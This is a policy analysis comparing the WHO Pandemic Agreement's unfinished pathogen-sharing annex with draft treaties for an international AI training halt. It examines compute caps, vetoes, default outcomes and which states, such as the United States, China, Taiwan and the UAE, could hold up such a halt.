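The African countries and the European Union (EU) proposed rival systems in July. Both included a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and legally binding contracts (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The proposals differed over who would control the genetic data and when a company would owe anything. The table draws on Cullinan (2026), *Pandemic Talks*, and on an EU proposal published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

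| | African "federated" model | EU "hybrid" proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the genetic data | The country of origin or a regional centre | Several databases, including open ones |
| When a manufacturer must sign | Before it gets access | Depends on the type of user and on whether there is an emergency |
| What it owes | 10% donated and 10% at cost | A target of 20% while a pandemic emergency lasts |
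| Non-profit researchers | Register and accept any terms the holder adds | Need not sign a contract |

The African model follows from Indonesia's experience. A genetic sequence is even easier to copy than a virus sample, so a country that publishes one has nothing left to bargain with. Under the federated model, a researcher would send a query to the country that holds the data, the analysis would run there, and only the result would leave. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) quotes Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, who argued that if WHO had to pursue a company for a contract years after the company had used the data, "they can just say no".

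Supporters of open data have a strong example in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus and companies began work on vaccines almost at once. Researchers also need to compare viral data with other data, such as those on human proteins, and closed databases make this harder. In response, the African proposal cites a European project on human genomes that already runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. That may be fast enough for a single query, but the delays could burden a laboratory that needs to combine thousands of datasets.

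A more basic weakness of the federated model is that sequences leak. Travellers carry a virus abroad, where a laboratory can sequence it and publish the result. Pakistan replied in November that availability somewhere was not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (quoted in Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is a fair answer, but a company in a hurry may settle for the leaked sequence. Control of the data is therefore most valuable in the first days of an outbreak, before the virus has travelled.

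KEI wants to attach the duty to the product instead. Anyone could use the data, but a manufacturer that wanted to sell a pandemic vaccine in a member country would need a contract with WHO. This gets around the leaks, and a company would not lightly refuse to sign if that closed the European market to it. But ministers would have to enforce the rule in the middle of a pandemic. Few would keep a working vaccine from their own voters because its manufacturer had not signed with WHO, and companies would know this. The rule would work much better if companies had to sign before any emergency, as the influenza manufacturers did.

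Negotiators also have not settled smaller points, such as which pathogens the annex covers and whether to leave out influenza, which already has the 2011 framework.

### Who gains from delay

Until the annex is in place, scientists continue to share sequences on existing platforms, and no company has to provide WHO with a share of its products, except for influenza. In the short run this benefits manufacturers and the countries that host them, because they get much of the access without the duties. Developing countries have no claim on the vaccines if a pandemic starts before the annex is in place.

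This doesn't show that wealthy countries are delaying on purpose. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, writing for Third World Network, blamed developed countries' reluctance to accept contracts at the point of access. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, blamed "ideological polarisation" and warned that it could derail the treaty, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. Delay could also hurt the EU, because countries that expect nothing in return may withhold samples, as Indonesia did. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reported after the September round that a few other delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. They may prefer waiting to accepting weak terms permanently.

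The United States probably gains the most. It has left WHO and takes no part in the talks, but is signing agreements with individual countries, some of which exchange pathogen data for health aid. Those agreements give it the data without the 20%. They also weaken the other side's position in Geneva, because a group of countries cannot credibly threaten to withhold data that some of its members have already promised to Washington. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compared these deals to termites in the wood of an unfinished house, according to KBIA.

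### The bargain first or the frame first

Neither method was quick. The influenza talks took about four years, and a pandemic began and ended during that time. Once the framework existed, however, each contract took effect when a company signed it. A manufacturer that refused to sign reduced WHO's share but could not block the other contracts. The Pandemic Agreement's annex has to satisfy the whole Assembly, and none of the treaty's other duties can begin until it does.

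Adopting the agreement before its annex settled the 20% figure and the principle that access and benefits stand on an equal footing. Developing countries now cite the article's demand for "legal certainty" when they ask for contracts. But the percentage was easier to agree on than the contracts. Indonesia and its allies could have had 20% on paper in 2025, and they are holding out for a point at which a company must sign a contract or go without the data.

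The bar on signature protects them while they do so. If the treaty had opened for signature in 2025, wealthy countries could have obtained its provisions on disease surveillance and left the annex unfinished for years. As it is, no country has to carry out a treaty duty before it knows the terms of the exchange. The drawback is that a pandemic may come before the annex is finished. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, a two-year delay carries a risk of about 6%. If governments thought there was a 20% chance each year of needing an AI halt, the same delay would carry a risk of 36%. These figures are only illustrative, but a safeguard that is tolerable when the event is rare may be reckless when it is likely.

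A halt treaty would face a similar quarrel if a few states held most of the advanced chips and the rest wanted a share of AI's benefits in return for joining, perhaps computing time on existing models for hospitals or research. The other states would offer to register their chips and not to host data centres for companies trying to evade the halt.

Advance contracts could work better for an AI halt than they do for vaccines. A vaccine manufacturer has to deliver its doses exactly when everyone wants them most, whereas a halt would free capacity, because chips that had been training new models could run existing ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 for training. If it has promised 10% of its chips to the other states on activation, it can supply all 10,000 from the idled chips. The promise would fail if inspectors could not tell ordinary use from training and had to switch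 the idle chips off. It would also fail if the company's government blocked foreign users, as India blocked vaccine exports, so the government would need to sign the contracts too.

If negotiators adopted the main text first and, like the Pandemic Agreement, barred signature until the annex was agreed, they would have no halt to use in an early crisis. They could instead open the treaty for signature at once with a provisional share, say 5% of computing time, that applied until the parties agreed on an annex. States without chips would then have a share from the start, and states with chips could not avoid the duty by stalling. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, urged something similar in November, when he told the pandemic negotiators that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", according to Cullinan.

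States without chips would also risk less than Indonesia did by joining before the bargain was complete. Indonesia could not take back a virus sample, but a state that refuses to host evasive data centres can start hosting them if the benefits never arrive. It should be more careful with steps it cannot reverse, such as closing a chip factory or revealing where its data centres are. The chip holders could also keep threatening to withdraw, because they would provide computing time remotely and could cut it off at any time. A single small state could not do much in reply. Its threat to leave would matter only if many others were ready to leave with it, which is why the African countries negotiate as a group.

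## Draft AI halt agreements: what they fix, what they defer and who decides

The pandemic negotiators adopted a treaty but left the hardest part of the deal to an annex. Two proposals for an AI halt would start restrictions immediately and leave open how governments could later lift them, while a third leaves even the threshold undecided.

### A cap that either of two states can keep in place

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty of fifteen articles with explanations of the drafting choices. Its central rule bans any training run above 10^24 operations, and any run above 10^23 that further trains an existing model. A new run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs permission, and anyone may carry out one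 below 10^22.

Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the cap with an undeclared cluster just under the limit would be impractical.

Some developers had already used more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they set the cap low to leave a margin for error. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

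Two bodies can change the figures once the treaty is in force. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, proposes new thresholds, which either council member can veto, but the other parties have no vote.

In an emergency, the Director-General can change the thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Suppose a new method makes runs of 10^24 operations dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the cap to 10^23. If either government withholds approval, the old cap returns on day 31. Ten thousand chips of the kind in the first example could then complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days.

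Even the 30-day period is uncertain, because one clause lets emergency changes stand for that long but another gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions in general. The draft also does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change after it lapsed.

The research limits cover the design of more efficient AI chips and work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body decides which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, again subject to either veto. Runs that need permission may use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method cannot be used at that scale until the technical body adds it. The ABM Treaty's clear default for future technologies, by contrast, applied only to deployment. The draft also restricts methods designed to evade the thresholds, and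 this restriction would probably cover a laboratory that merged thousands of small models into one large one.

### What a deadlock would leave in force

If the council cannot agree on a change, the existing cap stays. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. If the research limits did not slow this trend, then after three years a training run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train today. The state that wanted looser rules would then gain by blocking every revision. If the research limits worked, the cap would stay tight, and a deadlock would suit the state content with the halt.

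Deadlock has the opposite effect on inspections. Any party can request an inspection of a suspected secret site, but the council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own territory. The cap would remain in force, but inspectors could not check a site where a party might be breaking it. The oil-sharing treaty's rule would be safer, because it lets measures go ahead unless enough members vote to stop them. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having both governments verify compliance through their own intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learns.

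The council must also adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General, who serves for four years. The draft provides no fallback if the council fails to agree on either. One government could therefore leave the technical body without money, or without the only official who can make emergency changes. Drafters could easily fix this by keeping the old budget in force and the outgoing Director-General in office until the council agreed on new ones.

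A party can use force, however, without anyone's consent. If it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council reviews the action afterwards. A finding against the United States or China would presumably require that country's own vote, so in practice whichever state can use force has the right to decide when it is justified.

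### Two inspectors or an international agency

The draft also gives the American and Chinese governments a veto over individual training runs. In every country that joins, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve in writing any run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, and neither has a deadline or has to give reasons. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a translation model of this size would need both governments' consent, and either government could ask Brazil for an unrelated favour in return. The technical body can exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but any council member can veto the exemption.

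The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has what seems to be an earlier version of these rules, *Article IV*. There, an international agency, the ISIA, reviews the runs. A run may start if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period without limit by giving notice. Exemptions need approval from two thirds of the Executive Council, which differs from unanimity only if the council has at least three members. The agency shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation, whereas in the later draft the technical body shares it with Washington and Beijing.

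The agency version protects third countries better, because neither the United States nor China can stop those countries' research on its own. But the two rivals would have to rely on the agency's staff to recognise a dangerous run on the other's territory. Scher and colleagues believe each will insist on using its own analysis for verification, so their draft centralises only the functions they think must be central.

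### The case for few consenting parties

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty adapts best when few parties have to agree to a change. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a sensible revision, two parties will both accept it 81% of the time, and twenty will all accept it only 12% of the time. The same conclusion follows from Hart and Moore's yacht example, in which one unnecessary veto was enough to discourage a useful investment.

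Who the parties are matters at least as much as how many there are. If two rivals each independently accept a revision 60% of the time, they agree in only 36% of cases, while five friendly states that each accept it 90% of the time agree in 59%. The United States and China are the two states most likely to suspect that a proposed revision favours the other. Removing the smaller states' vetoes therefore makes the treaty easier to adapt, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between these two, which are the most difficult.

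The small council also excludes states whose help the halt needs. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines used to produce them, yet neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would have a vote. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would formally commit Taiwan to the halt, but it could still bargain over its chips, whatever the council's voting rule.

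States outside the council would take on a large commitment with little protection. The council can amend the treaty for everyone without these states' consent, and it must approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between parties. A state that objects can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that foresaw this might refuse to join, or demand a council seat first.

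Under the draft, states with specific leverage over AI development may join the council, but the parties will have to negotiate which states get seats. According to MIRI's *Summary*, however, the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist only of the two founders. Each new member would bring another veto, and either founder could refuse to admit a new member. Drafters could reduce conflict over admission by giving chip-supplying states a vote on equipment transfers but not on the compute cap.

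### A halt that ends unless everyone extends it

Finke also starts from a compute limit that applies immediately, and asks when governments should raise it. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveys specifies conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He proposes that the parties set up a new organisation at the start of the halt to spend up to five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.

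His reason for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to define adequate safety. Researchers might find better tests while the restrictions are in force, and governments could see how the restrictions affect safety research. Hart and Moore's advice would be to agree in advance on how a halt ends, because the parties' interests conflict most on that question.

The organisation would only propose the conditions, and the parties would have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke also writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so the restrictions would presumably lapse if the parties agreed on nothing.

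On that reading, the state that gains from deadlock is the one that expects to do best without restrictions. Suppose a two-year extension is worth 60 in total to two states, and that if the restrictions lapse, the leader expects 20 and the other state −20. If they bargain with equal skill, the leader ends up with 50 and the other state with 10. If the restrictions instead continued until both agreed to lift them, and each valued the extension at 30, each would receive 30. Making expiry the default therefore gains the leader 20, even if the parties always extend the agreement.

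Finke wants the parties' consent to guard against conditions that are too strict or too lax. If the limit expires by default, consent protects much better against strict conditions, because a state can reject them and wait for the limit to expire. A state that rejects conditions as too lax ends up with no limit.

The default also rewards preparing for the halt to end. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to expire could use the time to prepare for a burst of new development. A government that let its companies build data centres to use after expiry would have more to gain from a lapse, so it could ask for more in return for an extension.

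He assumes that NATO's 32 members and China sign. If each of the 33 had a 98% chance of accepting an extension, all 33 would accept only about half the time. As a variation, he suggests letting a chosen subset of signatories decide. If that subset were the United States and China, each would have a veto, as in MIRI's council. Either could still let the halt expire by vetoing an extension, whereas under the MIRI draft, which has no end date, either could keep the halt going by vetoing its end.

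A state could also become pivotal through the conditions. One condition Finke considers is the creation of a global AI development project, after which the limits could be relaxed. He points out that if a particular state had to take part in the project, it would have considerable influence over how long the restrictions lasted. It could demand concessions in return for letting the halt end.

### Safety institutes with the power to pause

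In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty that would allow frontier training to continue under supervision. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to study advanced AI, would test models above a compute threshold during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and the treaty would need both the United States and China.

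The threshold is an open term, which the institutes would set and revise. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals, which range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. They leave the decision to the institutes, which they consider best placed to make it, but propose no voting rule. They also note that China had no single official institute, only five institutions that together performed similar functions. The treaty would need to settle which of the five would represent China, and what would happen if the British institute wanted 10^24 and the American one 10^26.

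Disagreement over a particular model would be even harder to resolve. Each institute may be able to run its most thorough tests only on its own country's models, because those tests require security clearance and access to the model's inner workings. The other institutes would then have to accept the home institute's results. In effect, each state would hold the residual decision right for its own laboratories. Suppose a model could cause harm worth 30 worldwide, including 6 in its home country, and pausing its development would cost that country 10. An institute that considered only national interests would let development continue.

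The treaty's default when evidence is inconclusive is also ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer must stop. But states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the developer may continue. The evidence could be inconclusive in many cases because the science of testing is immature. The UK institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

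Researchers disagree about who should bear this burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's view that policymakers will need tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to show that their models are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. The proposal permits but does not require institutes to demand this evidence from developers. If an institute did not demand it, a company could benefit from leaving the evidence unclear.

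Even a clear finding would depend on the government to enforce it. The institutes would have formal authority to call for a pause, but the state would have real authority over the data centre. The pause would also apply to one model at a time, so foreign competitors would carry on while the government enforced it.

### What a standby version would change

| Proposal and term | Fixed or open at signature | Who decides later | Default outcome |
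|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: compute cap | Fixed at 10^24, adjustable | Technical body, with a US and a Chinese veto | Existing cap stays |
| Emergency changes | Open | Director-General, then the council after 30 days | Change lapses |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 | Open, case by case | US and Chinese inspectors | Run does not start |
| End of the halt | Open | Council by consensus | Halt continues |
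| Finke: conditions for relaxing the limit | Open | New body proposes, all parties agree | Restrictions lapse after five years |
| Scholefield and colleagues: threshold for oversight | Open | Safety institutes | None stated |
| Pausing a model | Open, case by case | Safety institutes decide, states enforce | Unclear |

None of the three proposals is a pure standby treaty. The bans in the MIRI draft and in Finke's proposal apply without a later decision to activate them. Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty comes closer because it requires a finding before a pause, but its audits begin immediately and no finding would stop training everywhere.

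Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous, and because once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as training. They add that chips would spread and become harder to track in the meantime. A standby treaty could address only this last problem, by registering and monitoring chips from the start.

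They want a text ready for when leaders decide to act, which MIRI expects could happen quickly after an alarming crisis or near miss. A draft prepared in advance would save writing time, but governments would still have to bargain over the cap, the council and the vetoes, because none would yet have accepted them.

A veto under the MIRI draft preserves the cap, but in a standby version that required the council to activate the halt by consensus, a veto would allow unlimited training to continue. Either government could then demand concessions in exchange for its vote. The treaty could avoid this by letting the Director-General activate the halt and keeping it in force until both council members agreed to lift it. Neither government is likely to accept that easily, since it would give an official a power that the draft now reserves for the two governments.

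The timetable would have to change too. The draft gives parties 120 days to move their large chip clusters into monitored facilities. In that time, ten thousand of the chips in the earlier example could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, forty times the cap. Under a standby version, parties would need to finish the move before activation. The treaty would also need a way to update the cap, because the research limits would not apply until then.

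Finke's five years would have to start at activation, or the treaty might expire before anyone used it. But his organisation could begin work at signature, and governments could try to agree on the conditions for ending a halt before they knew which of them would be ahead when it started.

Under a standby version, a safety institute's finding about one model could stop large training runs in every country. Governments would be more willing to enforce the pause because no paused company would fall behind its rivals. But they would be unlikely to let a single foreign institute stop their own laboratories, so the treaty would need a voting rule, which Scholefield and colleagues leave out.

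## Which states could hold up an AI halt

Some states could defeat a halt by not cooperating, whatever voting rule the treaty adopted. One can identify them partly by asking whether the halt would fail without a given state and how long the others would need to replace its cooperation.

The time the other members would need to find a substitute for a state's help limits what that state can demand. Suppose a halt is worth 5 a month less to them without its help. They should pay at most 2.5 for that help if they can find a substitute in two weeks, but up to 120 if finding one takes two years.

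### Existing chips and new supply

A halt has to deal with chips that are already running when it begins. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power was 78% in the first half of 2026.

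Even a small share of the world's AI chips can be enough to break a halt. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. A state with 1% of that would have 200,000. At the speed assumed earlier, they could together perform 10^24 operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in three and a half hours, and 10^26 in two weeks. Few states have a laboratory that could use so many chips well. In the others, the chips threaten a halt mainly if a foreign laboratory can rent them.

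New chips would soon matter too. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If total capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, nine months of output would equal everything that existed when the halt began. One month's output would add about 8%, not much less than China's whole share. Buyers would need time to install the chips, and many would order fewer during a halt, but a halt of a year or more would still need control over new supply.

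Chip suppliers usually exert pressure by refusing to sell. That would do little damage to a halt, which is easier to run with fewer chips. To hold up the halt, a supplier would have to sell to someone outside the treaty, hide where its chips went, or refuse to build activity meters into new ones. Its power therefore depends largely on whether a large buyer wants to evade the halt.

### The United States and China

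A halt would fail without the United States, and no other state could take its place. It hosts most of the chips and is home to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Because these companies are American, US law could also reach many data centres abroad. No government has announced what it would want in return for joining a halt, so the demands suggested in this section are conjecture. The United States might want an exemption for military models, or want other states to help pay for its idle data centres.

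China has far fewer chips, so it is less obvious that it could hold up a halt. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* describes a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. Yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones kept up their pace, the Chinese would take the lead in roughly that time. They might slow down, because part of their success, according to the study, comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A halt without China could therefore give the other states half a year or somewhat more, but it would probably not last.

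A halt would need China's consent even if the United States cut off its supply of computing power. The study estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates the rented share higher, at two fifths of the total. Even on that estimate, China would have about 2.8 million H100 equivalents left if the United States ended all of the rentals tomorrow. Those chips could perform about 10^26 operations a day, a hundred times the cap in the MIRI draft.

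China's likely demands are easier to guess than America's, because it has already made some of them. Four participants in the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* reports that before the Washington summit of September 2026, China again wanted looser chip controls and had separately sought relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. When a halt is activated, China might ask for both, along with a fixed end date so that the halt does not preserve America's lead.

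China may also wait until its consent is worth most. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* discussed the view that Xi was holding back concessions until September because he believed Trump would most need a success just before the midterm elections. If that view was right, an AI emergency would give Xi an even better moment to bargain.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have power over the supply of new AI chips, but little over a halt's first day, because neither has many of the existing chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs to an AI chip: the silicon wafer that carries the processor, the packaging that joins processor and memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI, and almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The memory comes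 from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

TSMC opened a plant in the United States in 2025, but the dependence on Taiwan remains, according to La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. Building enough capacity elsewhere would take years. Part of TSMC's advantage is its engineers' knowledge, which another country could not quickly copy.

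Taiwan would find it hard to exploit this position. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, points out that TSMC relies on machines from the United States and its allies, and that Washington has barred it from selling advanced chips to China since 2022. A threat to supply an evader would therefore put TSMC's production at risk. Taiwan has more to fear from a halt than most states. Many people have thought its chip factories help deter a Chinese attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield" that Lawfare discusses, and a long halt would make those factories less valuable. Taiwan might ask for a security guarantee or, since the MIRI draft gives it no vote, a seat on the council.

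South Korea matters to a halt because it can withhold memory chips from a country that evades it. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory, according to Epoch AI. Micron could replace South Korean memory in American chips, but that would not stop SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying an evader. Both Korean companies also run factories in China that depend on American permission for new equipment. Seoul might demand that this permission last as long as the halt.

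### The Netherlands and Japan

ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers, and companies in Japan supply other tools and chemicals that chip factories need. Neither country could affect a halt much at first, because factories can keep using the machines they have, at least until they need spare parts. Their cooperation would matter if the halt lasted long enough for a state outside it to equip new factories.

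Replacing that cooperation would take many years. In 2023, China's main lithography company announced a machine for making much older types of chip, but no factory has used it yet, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Heffernan also reports ASML's forecast that China will account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, all from older equipment. A halt treaty that blocked those sales would cost the Netherlands a lot, so the Dutch government would probably ask for compensation. Japan might ask for compensation too, or for help if China retaliated by withholding raw materials.

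### States that host data centres

Counting data centres is a poor way to find the states that could hold up a halt. Stanford's count for 2026 lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, although China has far more AI computing power than Germany or the United Kingdom. Ownership also matters. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where an activity takes place from the country where the company is headquartered, and warn that neither link alone gives a government control.

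In the United Arab Emirates, the two kinds of link lead to different governments. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a deal reported in May 2025 could bring the country 500,000 advanced chips a year, about three quarters for American companies and a quarter for G42, a state-backed Emirati company. If Washington ordered the American companies to stop training, G42 would still control 125,000 chips from each year's delivery. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations in just over three weeks. A halt that did not include the Emirates could therefore fail if G42 trained a frontier model or rented its chips to a laboratory that wanted to train one.

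In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". This works best before the chips are delivered, because once they are running in Abu Dhabi, Washington can refuse to send more but can't easily take back the ones it has sold. The Emirates might agree to switch them off in return for guaranteed deliveries after the halt.

The table brings these judgements together. The replacement times are rough, and the demands are conjecture.

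| State | Power over existing chips | Power over new supply | Time to replace its cooperation | Possible demand on activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Decisive | Large, through chip design and export rules | No substitute | Military exemptions, cost sharing |
| China | Enough to keep training | Small but growing | No substitute | End of chip controls, a fixed end date |
| Taiwan | Little | Nearly all advanced AI chips | Years | Security guarantee, a vote |
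| South Korea | Little | Much of the high-bandwidth memory | Years | Permission for its factories in China |
| Netherlands and Japan | Little | Machines for new factories | Many years | Compensation for lost sales |
| United Arab Emirates | Chips that local companies control | Sites and electricity | Months, if other states can cut off its customers | Guaranteed chips after the halt |

### Bargaining in the chip trade since 2022

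Governments have already used chips, machines and raw materials against one another, though they have rarely done so by exploiting an open term.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American toolmakers lost orders while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling, so Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules. Both agreed in outline in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July and the Dutch controls on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American ones. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023.

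No agreement had committed the Netherlands or Japan to follow American rules, so neither had an open term to exploit. This was ordinary pressure between allies, and neither government is known to have received much in return. For a halt, the delay is more worrying than any concessions, because an evader could likewise use the months of negotiation to buy what it needed.

American export licences for chips come closer to hold-up, although the government was dealing with companies, not another state. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules, but in April 2025 Washington required a licence for it anyway. In August the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), President Trump had first asked for 20%. This resembles hold-up because the H20 was worth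 little outside China, the rules left licences to the government's discretion, and the demand for money had no obvious connection with security.

The rare-earth dispute began later that year. Rare earths are metals used in many electronics, and China has some 90% of those needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In late September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China complained that this undermined a trade truce the two countries had reached that spring. On 9 October it announced that even foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

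Presidents Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the extension of the blacklist and China paused its new restrictions (TBPN Digest, *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze*, 2025). The deal was a one-year truce and left American controls on AI chips untouched (Sehgal and Harrison, *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*, 2025).

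The dispute began over an open term in the spring truce, which had not settled whether Washington could add to its blacklist. China responded with ordinary pressure, relying on its dominance in rare earths rather than on any right under the truce. It may have won more than the Busan deal records. In December Washington approved sales of a much better Nvidia chip, the H200, and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the policy change to fear of further trade disruption. Beijing later told its companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips instead.

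The Nexperia dispute overlapped with the one over rare earths. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China barred exports from the factory in Dongguan where Nexperia packages most of its chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow shipments for civilian use in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

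China again relied on ordinary pressure, since the two governments had no agreement with a gap to fill. But the dispute shared one feature with hold-up, because China could exploit a dependence that carmakers had built up over years. They had designed these cheap chips into their vehicles and needed months to approve replacements. Even a state that supplies only basic parts can therefore be hard to replace quickly.

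### Whether to link a halt to trade

Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The most obvious way to carry out such a threat is to restrict trade, especially in chips and chipmaking machines.

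A halt would freeze the ranking, so China would prefer no halt if it thinks it can catch up by continuing to train. The threat is meant to make China expect to fall further behind without a deal, so that a halt looks better. China also seems to have more to lose from a disruption. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

But China can make threats too. Suppose a halt is worth 100 in total to the two countries, and they again split the gain from agreement equally. Suppose also that American restrictions cost China 20 and the United States 5, while Chinese restrictions on rare earths cost the United States 20 and China 5.

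| Threats if there is no deal | No deal: US | No deal: China | Deal: US | Deal: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| American restrictions | 25 | 0 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Restrictions by both | 5 | −5 | 55 | 45 |

American restrictions alone raise the American share by 7.5. Once China responds, the shares return to their starting values, but if the talks fail, the two countries now get a combined total of 0 instead of 50. The Busan truce followed a similar exchange of threats. It is due to expire in January 2027, and the Shenzhen summit in November ended without an extension, as Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground*.

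Even if a threat worked, China would have a reason to cheat or leave as soon as the threat weakened, as in Fearon's lopsided deals. So Washington would probably have to combine any threat with an offer, such as an end date for the halt or a path towards looser chip controls.

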